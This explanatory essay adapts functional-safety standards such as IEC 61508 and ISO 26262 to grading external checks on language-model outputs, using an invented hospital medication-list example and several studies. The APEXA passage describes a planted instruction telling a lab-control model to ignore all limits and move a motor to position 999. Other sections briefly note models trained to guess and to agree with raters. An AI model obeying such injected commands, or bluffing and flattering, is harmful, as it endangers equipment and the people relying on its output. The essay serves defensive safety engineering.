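# Grading Checks on Language Model Outputs by Consequence: What Functional Safety Standards Can and Cannot Supply

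## Functional safety, integrity levels and checks on language model outputs

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on protective systems acting correctly when something goes wrong, such as a valve that shuts before a vessel bursts or a signal that stops a train short of an occupied track. Engineers decide how dependable each protective system must be by estimating how much harm the equipment could do without it, rather than making every system as dependable as possible. The best-known standard for this procedure is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Related standards apply the same idea to chemical plants, railways, cars and machines.

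A large language model (LLM) is trained on text and produces output by repeatedly choosing a likely next token, which is a word or part of a word. Some of its outputs are wrong, and an organisation that deploys an LLM cannot check every output equally thoroughly. A lawyer can read each line of a contract that a model has drafted, but nobody will read every chat reply and meeting summary with the same care. The organisation therefore needs a basis for deciding how thoroughly to check each output.

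The obvious way to grade checks on language model outputs is by the consequence of an error, and some fields already do this. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026), a review of LLMs in heating and ventilation, sorts deployments into four roles. In the first two, a person either decides whether to act on the model's advice or reviews its code and reports before they are used. In the third, the model sets comfort temperatures by itself, because little can go wrong. In the fourth, the model would control emergency ventilation or boiler shutdown without human oversight, but the review found no paper that did this. The sorting is sensible, but it doesn't specify how good the human review has to be or how many errors it may miss. Functional safety standards give numerical answers to similar questions, but for physical equipment.

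### Harm, risk and the equipment under control

*Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, uses the example of a pressure vessel that separates gas from liquid. The mixture inside can explode if it escapes. An automatic controller keeps the vessel running normally, but if an outlet valve closes unexpectedly, pressure builds and the vessel may burst.

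In IEC 61508, harm means physical injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, here the explosive mixture under pressure. A hazardous event is an event that may result in harm, here the overpressure. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and tolerable risk is the level of risk that people accept in a given context. Setting that level is uncomfortable because any level above zero accepts some harm if it is rare enough. Lundteigen gives the example of offshore oil and gas companies, which often tolerate the loss of a main safety feature, such as the escape routes, no more than once in 10,000 years.

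The vessel is the equipment under control, and the controller that runs it from day to day is its control system. A safety function is distinct from this routine control and puts or keeps the equipment in a safe state with respect to one specific hazardous event. On the vessel, a pressure sensor, a separate safety controller and a shutdown valve on the inlet together perform one such function. Each time the function is needed is called a demand.

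Engineers assess the risk as if the safety function did not exist. Fowler (2022), in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*, stresses this and criticizes some rail and air traffic practice in Europe, where assessors studied how reliable the safety systems were but neglected how much risk those systems removed. Fowler also interprets "equipment" broadly, as anything inherently hazardous, whether or not it is a machine. For example, traffic flowing along a road can be the equipment under control, the drivers' habit of avoiding pedestrians can be part of its control system, and a signal-controlled crossing can supply the safety function.

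### From hazard to integrity level

Until the 1980s most safety logic ran on electromechanical relays. When programmable controllers arrived, many engineers distrusted them because they thought software was hard to verify, easy to alter and able to hide a fault for years. IEC 61508, first published in 1998, set out the conditions under which industry could use these controllers. The second edition, from 2010, is still current, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the likely date of the third.

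The standard divides the life of a safety system into sixteen phases, from first concept to decommissioning. The work begins with hazard analysis, often a hazard and operability study. A team goes through the design section by section and combines quantities such as pressure or flow with guidewords such as "more", "less" and "reverse". When the team considers "more pressure" in the vessel, it identifies the closed outlet valve as a cause and the explosion as a consequence.

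Next comes the required risk reduction. Lundteigen supposes that the valve closes unexpectedly once a year and that the protection must make the resulting accident 1,000 times rarer. The severity is the same with and without protection, so the frequencies are enough:

Risk reduction factor = unprotected risk ÷ tolerable risk = (1 per year) ÷ (1 per 1,000 years) = 1,000

Allocation then splits this factor among the protections. In the example, a mechanical relief valve contributes a factor of 10 and the shutdown function a factor of 100. The two multiply to 1,000 only if a fault in one does not affect the other. A factor of 100 means that the shutdown function may fail at most once in 100 demands. Engineers use this probability to determine the function's safety integrity level (SIL) on the standard's four-step scale, where SIL 4 is the most demanding. One in 100 is on the border between SIL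 1 and SIL 2, and Lundteigen chooses the stricter level, SIL 2. The relief valve gets no SIL because the standard does not cover purely mechanical devices.

The integrity level determines how many hardware faults the function must survive and influences which programming languages, tools and reviews the developers use. For the vessel, SIL 2 and the failure data for the chosen parts require a second pressure sensor, but only one controller and one valve.

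Finally, engineers prove that the safety function meets its level by calculating its probability of failure, testing the installed system, and submitting the work to an independent assessment before start-up. The plant's owner then records failures and recalculates the probability for as long as the plant runs. If the probability is higher than the level allows, the owner tests the function more often or replaces parts.

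The table below combines the standard's two tables of levels. For a function needed at most once a year, the measure is the average probability that it fails dangerously on demand. For a function needed more often, or continuously, the measure is the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. The risk reduction factor in the third column is the reciprocal of the probability.

| SIL | Probability of dangerous failure on demand (needed at most once a year) | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour (needed more often, or continuously) |
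|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | ≥ 10⁻⁵ to < 10⁻⁴ | over 10,000, up to 100,000 | ≥ 10⁻⁹ to < 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | ≥ 10⁻⁴ to < 10⁻³ | over 1,000, up to 10,000 | ≥ 10⁻⁸ to < 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | ≥ 10⁻³ to < 10⁻² | over 100, up to 1,000 | ≥ 10⁻⁷ to < 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | ≥ 10⁻² to < 10⁻¹ | over 10, up to 100 | ≥ 10⁻⁶ to < 10⁻⁵ |

A rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour is about one dangerous failure in 11 years, and 10⁻⁹ per hour is about one in 114,000 years. If a function would have to be better than SIL 4, engineers usually redesign the plant instead. Some industries also rule out SIL 4 itself because they do not believe anyone can build and run a function that dependable. Railway signalling, however, relies on it.

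A SIL corresponds to a probability of failure and also places demands on how people design, document and test. These demands grow stricter as the level rises. Lundteigen explains that the probability is not enough on its own because the calculation leaves out some kinds of failure and relies on uncertain data. A SIL always belongs to a function rather than a component, so a "SIL 3 sensor" is shorthand for a sensor fit to serve in a SIL 3 function.

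Other industries have their own scales. ISO 26262 assigns automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) from A to D, with D the most demanding, based on a hazard's severity, exposure and controllability. Aviation's design assurance levels run in the opposite order, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. ISO 13849's performance levels for machinery run from a to e, with e the most demanding, and each corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour.

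### How protections fail

IEC 61508 sorts the failures of a safety system into two kinds by cause. A random hardware failure results from physical degradation at an unpredictable time. Ladkin (2018) puts this more bluntly as "your kit breaks" in *Systematic and random error in systems*, a post to a mailing list for safety specialists. Nobody knows which valve will stick next month, but the failure rate across many valves is steady enough to predict.

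A systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause such as a design error, and only a change to the design, manufacturing process, procedures or documentation can eliminate it. Examples in Lundteigen and Rausand's *Failures and Failure Classification* include a valve fitted the wrong way round, a programming error and an inadequate specification. The fault can go unnoticed for years, but it causes a failure whenever the triggering condition occurs. According to notes Ladkin quotes from the standard, engineers can predict the rate of random failures with reasonable accuracy, but not the rate of systematic ones. This is largely why a SIL sets requirements for working methods as well as a numerical target.

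The standard also distinguishes failures by their effects. A shutdown valve that does not close when it should has failed dangerously. If it closes when nothing is wrong, that counts as a safe failure, which interrupts production but does not reduce safety.

### Why a language model's outputs vary and go wrong

An LLM may give different answers to the same question. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software then draws one, with a setting called temperature controlling how much chance enters the draw. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, but the answers often still vary. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that a server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order of the arithmetic and therefore the rounding. A tiny difference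 is sometimes enough to change which token is most probable, and the rest of the text then differs too. tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026) reports that when Thinking Machines sent 1,000 identical requests to the model Qwen3-235B at temperature zero, it got 80 different answers. After the company rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 answers were identical.

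Variation can therefore be removed with some extra computing, but a perfectly repeatable model can still repeat a falsehood 1,000 times. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces false statements to two stages of training. In the first, a model that cannot tell false statements from true ones will, statistically, produce some false ones. Later, developers tune the model to score well on tests, and because most tests give no credit for "I don't know", this trains it to guess. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds two other explanations: Xu and colleagues proved in 2024 that no LLM can be free of false output across all inputs, and human raters, whose judgements shape the later training, tend to prefer answers that agree with them. A deployer should therefore expect an error rate above zero and plan for it, although these explanations do not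 establish how often a particular model will err on a particular task.

### Output classes and external checks

Each grade applies to an output class, which is a group of outputs from one deployment that share a use and a worst credible consequence. For example, a hospital's appointment letters are one class and its medication lists are another, even if the same model writes both.

An external check is anything outside the model, such as a rule, a test, a second model or a person, that examines an output before it takes effect. Further training of the model and instructions in its prompt do not count. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) makes much the same distinction, singling out guardrails that act at runtime and independently of the underlying model.

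*APEXA* (2026) describes a working system in which LLM agents help run experiments at a synchrotron, a large X-ray source, and can issue commands to its motors. Before any command reaches a motor, ordinary server code applies five fixed checks, which cover the limit switches, the permitted range of positions, moves of more than half the range, speed, and the duration of continuous motion. If a planted instruction tells a model to ignore all limits and move to position 999, and the model complies, the code still blocks the command. But the checks cover only what their rules describe, so a command to move to a permitted position that is wrong for the experiment would pass all five.

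*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) states this limit mathematically. If a model can output any text of finite length, a guard program can block every forbidden text and no allowed ones exactly when the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can tell for each text whether it breaks the rule. "No position above 500" is decidable, but "No false statement about the patient" is much harder to turn into an algorithm. For rules like the second, a deployer needs to know a check's miss rate, which is the share of wrong outputs it lets through, and its false alarm rate, which is the share of correct outputs it blocks or flags.

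### The language model as equipment under control

The proposal for applying functional safety to LLMs is to treat the LLM as the equipment under control and the external check as the safety function, then follow the IEC 61508 procedure for each output class.

| Functional safety | Language model deployment |
|---|---|
| Equipment under control | The LLM, producing one class of output |
| Hazardous event | A wrong output takes effect |
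| Demand | A wrong output arrives at the check |
| Safety function | The external check |
| Dangerous failure | A miss |
| Safe failure | A false alarm |
| Probability of failure on demand | The miss rate |
| Integrity level | How dependable the checking of that class must be |

The closest precedent from a standards body is a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which India has adopted word for word as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). Its scope includes using conventional safety functions to protect equipment that an AI system controls, but most of it covers AI inside the safety function, which the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 does not permit. A deployer who uses a second LLM as the check has the same problem, because the check is itself an AI system.

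In that report the AI is the controller, not the equipment, and an LLM that issues commands or drafts instructions does, strictly speaking, look more like a control system. The distinction hardly affects the size of the risk, since the unprotected risk covers equipment and control system together, but it limits how much credit a deployer can claim for the model's own accuracy. Under a rule that Fowler quotes, anyone who claims that a control system fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours must also build that system to the standard. An LLM deployer could therefore use the model's measured error rate to estimate how often demands on the check arise, but could not argue that the model is good enough to need no check.

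The dangerous failures in this row happen in different ways. The shutdown valve usually fails because something has broken or stuck, whereas a check on text can run exactly as built and still pass a wrong dose because it cannot recognise the error. IEC 61508 can accommodate this, at least on Fowler's reading, in which the target probability covers three cases: a safety function that does not operate, one that operates but is ineffective in the circumstances, and one that operates corruptly. The second is likely to be the most common for an output check. The third would be a check that changes a right dose to a wrong one, which adds a new risk.

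"Safe failure" also fits language model checks less well than it first appears. A vessel can stay safe for a week with its inlet shut, but a patient may not be safe if a filter withholds their discharge instructions. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* notes more generally that refusals alone do not guarantee safety.

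## Finding out what a wrong output can do

If a patient's discharge instructions may contain an error, whether the hospital should withhold or send them depends on what they say and who will act on them. Analysts use hazard analysis to settle such questions before anyone sets an integrity level or picks a check. For an LLM deployment, they describe the use, divide the outputs into classes, list how each class can be wrong, trace each error to the harm it could do, and record the existing safeguards against that harm.

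### Describing the use and dividing the outputs

Engineers know how much pressure is too much for a pressure vessel because it has a design pressure, but an LLM has no comparable definition of a correct output. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy Adelard wrote for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, gives this lack of specification, along with the opacity of the model's workings, as a reason why hazard analysis of AI is "very difficult". It recommends that analysts consider the whole system around the AI, including the people in it, before they turn to the AI component. This advice is practical for language models because a pharmacist, for example, can explain quite exactly what happens when a dose is wrong, even though nobody can list everything that might go wrong among a model's billions of parameters.

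A useful description of how the model is used covers the material it works from, who reads the output, what they do with it and how soon. It must also define a correct output, because otherwise nobody can recognise a wrong one.

In an invented example, a hospital uses an LLM to draft three documents for each patient who is going home, based on the patient's ward notes and drug chart. The narrative describes the hospital stay for the family doctor. The medication list, for the patient and the pharmacist, gives each drug, its dose and how long to take it. The appointment letter gives the date and place of a routine follow-up visit. Of the 200 medication lists the model drafts each day, four (2%) contain a wrong drug or dose.

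The three documents belong in separate output classes because their errors have different consequences. A patient may swallow a wrong dose the same evening. A mistake in the narrative may mislead the family doctor weeks later, although the doctor has other records and usually has time to question it. A wrong date in a routine letter usually leads only to a missed visit. If the hospital also let the model write urgent cancer referrals, a wrong date could delay a diagnosis, so those letters would need their own class.

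An error in a lower class can do the same harm as one in a higher class. If the narrative mentions that the ward doubled the patient's dose of blood thinner, the family doctor may prescribe from that sentence without opening the medication list. The hospital can either treat the narrative as strictly as the list or keep doses out of it, and keeping them out is much less work.

### Prompting words for text

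*From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) lists the hazard and operability study among the risk management strategies that developers of LLM systems could borrow. The usual guidewords include "no", "more", "less", "reverse", "as well as", "part of", "other than", "early" and "late". A team that analyses text can combine them with the parts of the document (drug, dose, frequency, duration, recipient and time of arrival) instead of with pressure or flow.

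System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed, starts from control rather than from deviations. As Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, explain, its premise is that most accidents in software-heavy systems begin with unsafe interactions between components that each work as designed. That describes a language model better than a broken valve does. The analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them, then draw a diagram of who controls what. For each control action they ask when it would be unsafe, and the answer takes one of four forms:

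- nobody gives the action when it is needed;
- somebody gives it when it causes a hazard;
- it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- it stops too soon or goes on too long.

*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) applies a six-item version of this checklist to a system containing LLMs. For every unsafe action, it also looks for loss scenarios, the states or events that could cause the action.

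A medication list works as a control action because people follow it. The table shows both methods applied to the invented hospital's list.

| Guideword | STPA form | Error in the medication list | Possible harm | What may already stand in the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Not given | A blood thinner that the patient still needs is missing | Stroke | The patient asks about the missing tablet |
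| As well as | Given, unsafe | A drug that the ward stopped is still there | Bleeding, kidney damage | The pharmacist queries the combination |
| More | Given, unsafe | Methotrexate once a week becomes once a day | Fatal poisoning | Dose limits in the pharmacy's software |
| Reverse | Given, unsafe | "Stop ibuprofen" becomes "continue ibuprofen" | Kidney failure | The family doctor notices at the next visit |
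| Other than | Given, unsafe | The list goes to another patient | Wrong treatment, loss of privacy | The recipient reads the name at the top |
| Late | Wrong time | The list arrives after the patient has gone back to the old tablets | Double dosing | The ward explains the changes at discharge |
| More (duration) | Too long | A seven-day antibiotic course has no end date | Side effects, resistance | The pharmacist supplies only seven days' worth |

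In STPA's terms, the narrative is feedback to a controller rather than a command, because it influences what the family doctor believes about the patient. The analysts should therefore ask what wrong decision it could lead the doctor to make. For example, a false statement that the patient has no allergies is dangerous because the doctor may then prescribe a drug the patient is allergic to.

Loss scenarios are useful because one cause can produce many errors. If the hospital's software passes yesterday's drug chart to the model, every list drafted that morning may be out of date, even though the model copied the chart accurately each time. Analysts using only guidewords would record these errors as several unrelated rows.

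The table also gives the hospital an early idea of what a check will need. A rule with dose limits can catch daily methotrexate, but a check needs the drug chart as well as the draft to catch a missing blood thinner, because a list without one looks normal. The entries in the last column are assumptions until somebody measures them. The hospital should record them but trace each error as if nobody were checking, following the rule that engineers assess a risk as if its safety function were absent.

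### How much harm real errors could do

Such a table shows what could happen but not which rows matter most in practice. Finding that out requires collecting real errors and grading their consequences, which researchers seldom do. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites a review of 30 such studies, only one of which analysed the harm that the model's errors might cause.

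The most detailed grading comes from Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They ran 18 experiments, each with a different prompt or workflow, on 25 transcripts of mock primary care consultations. This produced 450 clinical notes, nearly all written by OpenAI's GPT-4. Two doctors from a group of 50 marked each note. They checked every sentence of the note against the transcript and labelled it a hallucination if the transcript had no evidence for it. They also looked for relevant sentences in the transcript that the note had left out. A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management if left uncorrected.

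| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences examined | 12,999 in notes | 49,590 in transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (16.7% of omissions) |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to lead to harm. That is true of a single error, but omissions were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one. A deployer protecting patients should care about the total number of major errors, and so should worry at least as much about omissions.

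Of the hallucinations, 43% were fabrications and 30% were negations, in which the note denied something clinically relevant. The rest mixed up topics or gave a cause nobody had mentioned. Major hallucinations appeared most often in the plan, the section that lists next steps for colleagues and patients. This supports splitting a document by how readers use each part, as the invented hospital does.

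The prompt made a large difference. A revised prompt cut major hallucinations from 4 to 1 and major omissions from 24 to 10 over the same 25 transcripts. When the researchers instead had the model extract a list of facts before writing the note, there were 25 major hallucinations and 47 major omissions. The pooled rates in the table mix good configurations with bad ones, so they do not predict how any one product will perform. A hazard analysis also applies to only one configuration, so a deployer who changes the prompt needs to review the analysis.

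The study has other limits. It tested one model that is now old, and all its authors worked for Tortus AI, whose own product supplied the starting prompts. The study's likelihood scale is also too coarse for the calculations in IEC 61508, because every error rarer than 1% falls into the lowest band.

For each of 256 patients with acute poisoning, *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared the physician's original record with records written by two newer models, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Three senior emergency physicians, who did not know the source of each record, scored its potential harm from 0 to 7, where 4 means permanent harm and 7 means death. The average was below 1 for all three sources, but 5 of GPT-5.1's records and 8 of DeepSeek's scored 4 or more, against 2 of the physicians'. These counts are small, but the averages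 hide them, so an average is the wrong summary for finding out what a wrong output can do. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* also found a low average potential for harm per error, which does not rule out a few dangerous errors.

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) graded advice rather than summaries. They took 100 real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for an opinion and added 1,000 variants. Specialists and other physicians rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm. Across 20 LLMs and 4 clinical AI tools that look up medical sources, following the advice directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test.

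The study also calculated the effect of doing nothing, and found potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. A filter that blocked all the advice and put nothing in its place would therefore have been more dangerous than the worst system tested, so blocking can't be assumed to be a "safe failure". In practice, a doctor is usually still working on the case after an answer is blocked, which makes the actual harm from blocking lower, but a hazard analysis should include a row for it.

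### Whether a language model can do the analysis

Filling in hazard tables is slow, repetitive work for experts, so many researchers have tried using LLMs to do it. The LLMs have been better at suggesting hazards than at rating them.

When an LLM suggests hazard scenarios, the structure of the task seems to matter a good deal. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) found that the model and the prompt style both affected whether scenarios were valid and realistic. When another algorithm first set the combination of factors and the LLM only wrote the narrative, the spread of the realism scores fell from 0.12 to 0.02. The study still recommends expert review of every scenario.

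Tetteh and colleagues built a tool that creates an empty slot for each of the four unsafe forms of every control action. The LLM must fill each slot or explain why it does not apply, so it cannot skip one by accident. However, the LLM also writes the list of controllers and actions from which the tool makes the slots. If that list leaves out the daughter who sorts her father's tablets, the tool will make no slots for her actions, and the analysis will miss them even if every slot is filled.

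Using models from five vendors, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. These counts are a poor measure of quality because a complicated system has more actions to get wrong. The tables were also hard to compare. An early version of the tool reported total disagreement between two models because they had given the same controller different names. Matching by shared words still found fewer pairs than matching by meaning, by 43 to 61 percentage points. A deployer who gets different tables from two models cannot tell from the mismatch alone whether one table omits a hazard.

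Tetteh and colleagues also applied STPA to the tool itself and found hazards such as an unlogged LLM call and a report emailed with unresolved errors. A pair of strong models derived all eight of the tool's governance rules from its design, while a weaker pair derived three, so the results of such an analysis depend on which models carry it out.

Rating the hazards is harder. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 hazard analyses from the car industry, all about a vehicle driving forward when it should not, and tested nine LLMs on 1,000 of them. The models had to describe what could happen and who was at risk, then choose the ratings that determine the ASIL. Certified engineers supplied the reference answers.

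The models identified the people at risk almost perfectly. But on the causal chain from malfunction to accident, none scored above 0.200 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the abstract says the hazard descriptions were often "plausible". One model described a collision on a straight urban road but left out that the road ran downhill and that the other car was 33 metres ahead. Both details affect whether the driver can react in time.

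The best result on the ASIL itself was 0.261, on a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare levels the same weight as common ones. A few simple handwritten rules scored 0.171 and beat 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. The direction of the errors is more worrying than the scores, because the models rated 14.9% of the cases that needed an ASIL as needing none. This rose to 41.0% when the prompt asked them to write out their reasoning first. A deployer who let a model grade its own output classes this way would risk leaving dangerous ones with no special check.

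Work on machinery looks more encouraging at first. Iyenghar (2025), in *Clever Hans in the Loop?*, had ChatGPT analyse the risks of four kinds of equipment, including weaving machines and printing presses. Its answers fully matched the reference analyses, but only after rounds of feedback from an expert. *Empirical Evaluation of Reasoning LLMs in Machinery Functional Safety Risk Assessment* (2025), a later paper by Iyenghar, tested six models without expert feedback on choosing the performance level that a machine's safety function requires. Fixed rules determine this level from the severity of the injury, the frequency of exposure and the possibility of avoiding harm. With the rules in the prompt, accuracy was close to the maximum on hazards described in the style of the standard, and the models stayed reliable on engineers' free-text descriptions. Without the rules, step-by-step reasoning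 made the results erratic and often too high.

The two benchmarks' results are compatible. The machinery task offers two options for each factor, and the descriptions often settle which one applies. In *SAFARI*, the models had to judge whether a driver could avoid the accident, which was one of the main things they got wrong. Once people have agreed on the factors, a lookup table can give the level without an LLM.

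Automatic graders could rate the severity of each output as it appears, which would avoid the need to define classes, but a grader built on GPT-5 did much worse on responses than on prompts in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026). The study, conducted at Microsoft, used 1,250 pairs of prompts and responses. People had labelled each text as safe or as low, medium or high in severity for sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm. On the measure used in *SAFARI*, the grader scored 0.745 on the prompts and 0.356 on the responses. It found 48% of the harmful labels among the responses, and only 23% of its alarms were correct. Its overall accuracy was still 93% because most responses were harmless.

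Grading the request instead of the response would not work either. In 40 pairs the response was more severe than the prompt, and in 32 of these the prompt was safe. The larger problem for a hospital is that such scales measure offensive or dangerous content, which a polite sentence giving a tenfold overdose does not contain.

### Several readers, open uses and harm that is not physical

The danger from a text depends on who reads it, whereas a pressure vessel endangers anyone near it. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026) describes summaries that clinicians may use to review a patient's records, hand over care to colleagues and prepare for a conversation with the patient. A doctor who reads "Continue warfarin as before" will look up the dose, but a patient who reads it may take whatever warfarin is in the cupboard.

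The usual reply is to grade for the worst credible case, which here means grading the sentence for the patient if patients are at all likely to see it. The analyst has to apply "credible" strictly, because with enough imagination one can trace a death to almost any document, including an appointment letter. If every class ends up with the top grade, the hospital is back to spreading its reviewers' attention evenly. Narrowing the readership, for example by producing a separate version for patients, is often better because it actually makes the worst case milder.

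The harm a wrong output can do is harder to assess for a general-purpose chatbot because nobody can list its uses. *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, an early evaluation of medical question answering, asked raters how much harm could result if people acted on a model's answers. It warned that the ratings were subjective because the work assumed no specific intended use, and noted that physicians often differ on severity even when they know the setting. In *First, do NOHARM*, experts rated specific actions for specific patients, and they agreed to within two points on 95.5% of the actions that were clearly appropriate or inappropriate. The two studies used different scales, but comparing them suggests that much of the disagreement comes from leaving the use unspecified.

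The remedy is to restrict what the system can be used for. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) recommends that developers match their evaluation to the intended users, the system's place in the workflow, its autonomy and the consequences of error, which is possible only if somebody has fixed all four. The restriction needs to be built into the software. A notice that a chatbot does not give medical advice will not stop anyone from asking for it, whereas the invented hospital's system can produce only three kinds of document. The method therefore suits an organisation that deploys a model for a known purpose much better than it suits the company that trained the model. The provider of an open chatbot can still analyse the uses it foresees, but some uses will always remain unanalysed.

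The last difficulty is that IEC 61508's definition of harm does not cover every harm a wrong output can cause. If an appointment letter from an HIV clinic goes to the wrong address, nobody is injured, but the patient may lose a job or a marriage. Other LLM outputs can cost people money or lead to unfair treatment.

Some analysts have extended the scale. The consequence table that Asgari and colleagues used, which draws on medical device practice, gives the same rank to severe psychological trauma to one patient and a severe injury from which one patient should soon recover. Someone had to judge these equally bad, since no measurement could have settled it. For losses of privacy or money, a hospital could write a separate scale for each kind of harm and grade the class by the highest rating.

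Some harm is not caused by any single output. If a model describes women's pain slightly less urgently than men's, each narrative may pass every check, and the worst credible consequence of any one of them is small. The harm appears only across thousands of patients. To catch it, the analysts have to add a row for the class as a whole, with a year's narratives as the unit. The protection for that row would be a regular statistical comparison, because a check on individual drafts would not detect the difference.

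## Assigning a level to each class of output

The hazard table for the hospital's medication list records that a wrong line can kill a patient, but not how dependable the check on that list must be. Under functional safety standards, an analyst finds the required level by rating a few factors in words and combining the ratings in a chart or table. Regulators' and researchers' schemes for AI work in much the same way, although they rate different things.

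### The risk graph of IEC 61508

IEC 61508 offers several methods for choosing a SIL. One of them, the risk graph, needs very little data. The analyst rates four factors in order and follows a branch of the graph at each rating. The first factor is consequence, which has four categories: minor injury, serious permanent injury or one death, several deaths, and very many deaths. The second is how often people are exposed to the danger, and the third is whether they could avoid the harm once the event begins. The fourth is how often the unwanted event would happen without the safety function.

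The table shows the standard's example graph for the second step of consequence, serious permanent injury or one death.

| People are exposed | They can avoid the harm | Event very unlikely | Event unlikely | Event likely and frequent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely | Sometimes | No requirement | No special requirement | SIL 1 |
| Rarely | Almost never | No special requirement | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
| Often | Sometimes | No special requirement | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
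| Often | Almost never | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |

A wrong medication list can kill one patient, so the branch for a single death applies. Exposure is frequent because the patient takes tablets every day, but a pharmacist or the patient may notice the error in time. Errors are also frequent, since the invented hospital's model produces four wrong lists a day. The result is SIL 2, or SIL 3 if the hospital decides that hardly anyone would notice the error.

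Words like "unlikely" mean little without numbers, and the standard leaves each industry to set them. In an example calibration from IEC 61511, the standard for process plants, the highest frequency band covers about one to ten events a year. The hospital has 1,460 wrong lists a year. A model with a hundredth of the error rate would still produce about 15, so both models would get the same frequency rating on the graph.

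The graph also pairs the worst credible consequence with the frequency of every error, although most wrong lists would not kill anyone. This overstates the risk, while the cut-off at the top of the frequency scale understates it, and there is no reason to expect the two to cancel. A hospital could reduce the overstatement by putting lists that contain methotrexate, blood thinners or similarly dangerous drugs in a separate class and counting only the errors in that class.

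### Severity, exposure and controllability in ISO 26262

The car industry's standard has three factors, each with numbered ratings.

| Rating | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light or moderate injury | Very low probability | At least 99% of drivers can avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe injury, survival probable | Under 1% of operating time | 90% to 99% can |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or death | 1% to 10% of operating time | Fewer than 90% can |
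| 4 | – | Over 10% of operating time | – |

The standard lists the ASIL for every combination of ratings, but adding the three numbers gives the same result. A total of 10 is ASIL D, 9 is C, 8 is B and 7 is A. A total below 7 is "quality management", meaning that the manufacturer's ordinary quality processes are enough. A zero rating on any factor, for example because a fault cannot injure anyone, removes the need for an ASIL.

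For the medication list, severity is S3 because a wrong dose can be fatal. Exposure is E4 because patients act on nearly every list they receive. If somebody would notice between 90% and 99% of errors before they did harm, controllability is C2. The total is 9, so the list gets ASIL C.

Exposure here refers to the situation in which a fault would be dangerous, such as driving fast on a bend, not how often the fault occurs. The model's 2% error rate therefore does not affect the ASIL, and a model that erred in 0.02% of lists would also get ASIL C. This is useful for language models because vendors replace them every few months, and a level that depends only on the use does not need recalculating each time. The error rate belongs in the calculation of how many errors the check may miss.

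### The matrix of IEEE 1012

IEEE 1012, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers' standard for verifying and validating systems, software and hardware, includes an example matrix that assigns integrity levels from 1 to 4 according to consequence and likelihood. The consequences are catastrophic (which includes loss of life), critical, marginal and negligible, and the likelihoods are reasonable, probable, occasional and infrequent. A catastrophic error gets level 4 if it is reasonable or probable, level 4 or 3 if occasional, and level 3 if infrequent. Several other cells also contain two levels, and the user chooses between them. The medication list is plainly at level 4, since four lists a day are wrong.

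The consequences in this matrix include financial and social loss, so a hospital could grade a misdirected letter from an HIV clinic on the same scale as a wrong dose.

Each level has a minimum set of verification and validation tasks, which grows with the level. At level 4 the standard generally calls for a separate organisation, with its own management and budget, to do these tasks. A task list is easier to apply to a language model than a failure rate target, because a deployer can complete it without first knowing how often the check fails. But it gives less assurance, since a hospital can complete every task and still have a check that misses a third of the errors.

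### Schemes made for AI

A January 2025 draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, proposes a matrix for AI models that help produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The matrix rates model risk by combining model influence and decision consequence. Model influence is how much the model's output contributes to a decision compared with other evidence. Decision consequence is how bad the outcome of a wrong decision would be and how probable that outcome is. The higher the model risk, the stricter the performance criteria and the more documentation the FDA may request.

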